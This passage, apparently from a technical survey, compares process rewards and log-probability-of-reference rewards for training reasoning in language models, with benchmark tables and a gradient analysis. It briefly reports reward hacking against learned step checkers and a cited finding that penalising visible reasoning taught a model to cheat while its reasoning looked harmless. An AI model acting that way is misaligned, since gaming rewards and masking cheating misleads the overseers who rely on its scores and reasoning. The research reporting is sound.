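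With a penalty, though, a model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a hard problem would learn to stop trying, and would then produce no more successes to learn from. It may be better to add the penalty late in training, or only for questions of fact, where further attempts are unlikely to produce the missing knowledge.

### Checking each step

A process reward scores each step separately, so it can penalise "14 boxes of 12 pens make 158 pens" even if the solution ends with the right answer, 138. Puduppully and colleagues summarise two early studies. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark errors in GSM8K solutions. Models trained only on final answers gave about as many wrong answers as models trained on steps, but more of their right answers came from wrong steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that grading by the final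 answer gives full credit to flawed solutions that end correctly. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems and used them to train a model that scores steps.

Step-level rewards have not become standard since then. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published recipes for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 rely mainly on outcomes. Labels are one obstacle, because an expert has to read the whole solution, and even experts disagree about what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong. The scoring model also has to evaluate every attempt during training, and it becomes less accurate as the trained model's attempts become less like the solutions the scoring model learned from.

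A learned step checker is also easier to exploit than a comparison of final answers. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a step checker's score as its only reward fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. In another experiment, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the responses. The reward was meant to measure reasoning but partly measured wording, as the imitation loss does. Rewards based on visible reasoning can also teach a model to cheat while its reasoning looks harmless, as penalising bad reasoning did in a study cited by Puduppully and colleagues.

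Step checkers may be more useful in a limited role. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that uses a step checker only when every attempt at a problem fails. Outcome rewards give no signal in that case, so even a rough estimate of which attempt got furthest can help. This method avoided the exploitation seen when the step score was the whole reward.

In formal mathematics, step checking is much more reliable because a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every inference. But it can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proofs. The findings included statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. The iGSM program has a similar gap. It checks which quantities a step combines but not whether the step should add or multiply them, so on problems with 23 operations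 it passed 109 solutions with wrong answers.

### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

Often no program can check an essay, an explanation or an informal proof. A language model can instead grade each response against a list of criteria, but this brings back the errors that such judges make. In a medical experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training.

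Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no judge, using the log-probability of a reference answer after the model's own reasoning as the reward. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. The table compares this reward with a right-or-wrong reward on two sets of math problems. The first figure in each pair is accuracy when the model always takes the most probable token, and the second is accuracy when it samples.

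| Model and test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | 17.1% / 10.8% | 42.7% / 41.4% | 43.3% / 34.7% |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2% / 16.6% | 55.9% / 55.4% | 56.8% / 44.2% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1% / 5.2% | 28.6% / 28.5% | 32.4% / 18.0% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0% / 11.0% | 38.3% / 38.6% | 37.9% / 25.8% |

The new reward does as well or better when the model outputs its most probable tokens, but clearly worse when it samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the logarithm severely penalizes confidence in a wrong answer, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible ones. This spread lowers only sampled accuracy, as long as the right answer remains the most probable. It can be useful to someone who wants to know how certain the model is.

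The results were very different for long answers. On a collection of proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long responses, models trained with the log-probability reward gave the reference answers almost exactly the same probability as models trained with SFT without any reasoning. For the Llama model on proofs, perplexity fell from 3.62 to 3.04 with either method. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the reference text, so we do not know whether either method produced better proofs.

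On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from an average of 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting markers. In all four long-answer experiments, it ended up between 5 and 17 tokens long. Measures that kept the reasoning longer made the results worse. A related study trained about ten times as long, and reasoning there eventually led to better predictions than SFT, so the shorter training here may partly explain the result.

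### How the wording comes back

The gradient of the log-probability reward explains why training on long answers becomes so similar to SFT. With z for the model's reasoning and a* for the reference answer, it is the average over sampled reasoning of

log p(a* | x, z) × ∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(a* | x, z)

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The second is an ordinary SFT step on the reference answer. If the answer is "138", there is hardly any wording to imitate, so both parts favour correctness. If the answer is a proof of several hundred tokens, the second part is the imitation loss described at the start, which weights every token equally.

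The first part has the same problem, because the reward is also a sum over all the answer's tokens. Suppose a proof has 300 tokens and one of them names the key idea. Good reasoning raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 2.2 nats to the reward. But if the reasoning also makes the model's style slightly less like the reference, and the probability of each of the other 299 tokens falls from 0.70 to 0.69, that subtracts 4.3 nats. Training would then discourage the reasoning that led to the key idea.

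Using the probability itself instead of its logarithm does not help. The probability of a long answer is practically zero regardless of the reasoning, and the models in the proof experiments learned nothing from it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, changed how the reward combines the tokens. Their most successful version on the Llama models adds up the probabilities of the answer tokens, each multiplied by a weight:

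R = Σ wᵢ cᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to −log of the token's probability without reasoning

Here cᵢ is the probability of the i-th reference token after the model's reasoning. A token that had a probability of 0.1 without reasoning counts about 22 times as much as one that had 0.9. The model earns a reward only if its reasoning raises the total above what it would be without reasoning. This makes it harder to collect reward from tokens that are already easy to predict. The reasoning stayed long throughout training.

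The team trained three base models on 200,000 questions and answers from a general instruction dataset and tested them on nine benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's reported average was 56.2 with the new method and 46.0 with SFT on the same data. The nine scores in the paper's table average 54.5 and 43.3, so the gap is about the same. The method also beat SFT on the other two models, by 3.5 and 6.3 points, while a plain log-probability reward did worse than SFT on both. This result is more encouraging than Kwiatkowski and colleagues', although the studies differ in their models, data, tests and rewards.

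The new weights still can't distinguish tokens that are hard to predict because they require reasoning from tokens that are hard to predict because the writer had a free choice. If the reference proves a theorem by induction and the model's reasoning finds a valid direct proof, that reasoning may lower the probability of the words "base case" and receive no credit. The gradient also retains a term that trains the model on the reference answer, with each token weighted by wᵢcᵢ. If all the wᵢ were equal, this would be the DFT weighting divided by the length of the answer.

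The benchmarks are a poor test of how much this matters, because most have short answers that a program can check. The largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B was on GSM8K, from 29.0% to 76.0%. Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline, since Chandra and colleagues had brought the same base model to 58% with SFT on a teacher's correct traces. On IFEval, which tests whether longer responses follow instructions, the score rose only from 58.3 to 59.0.
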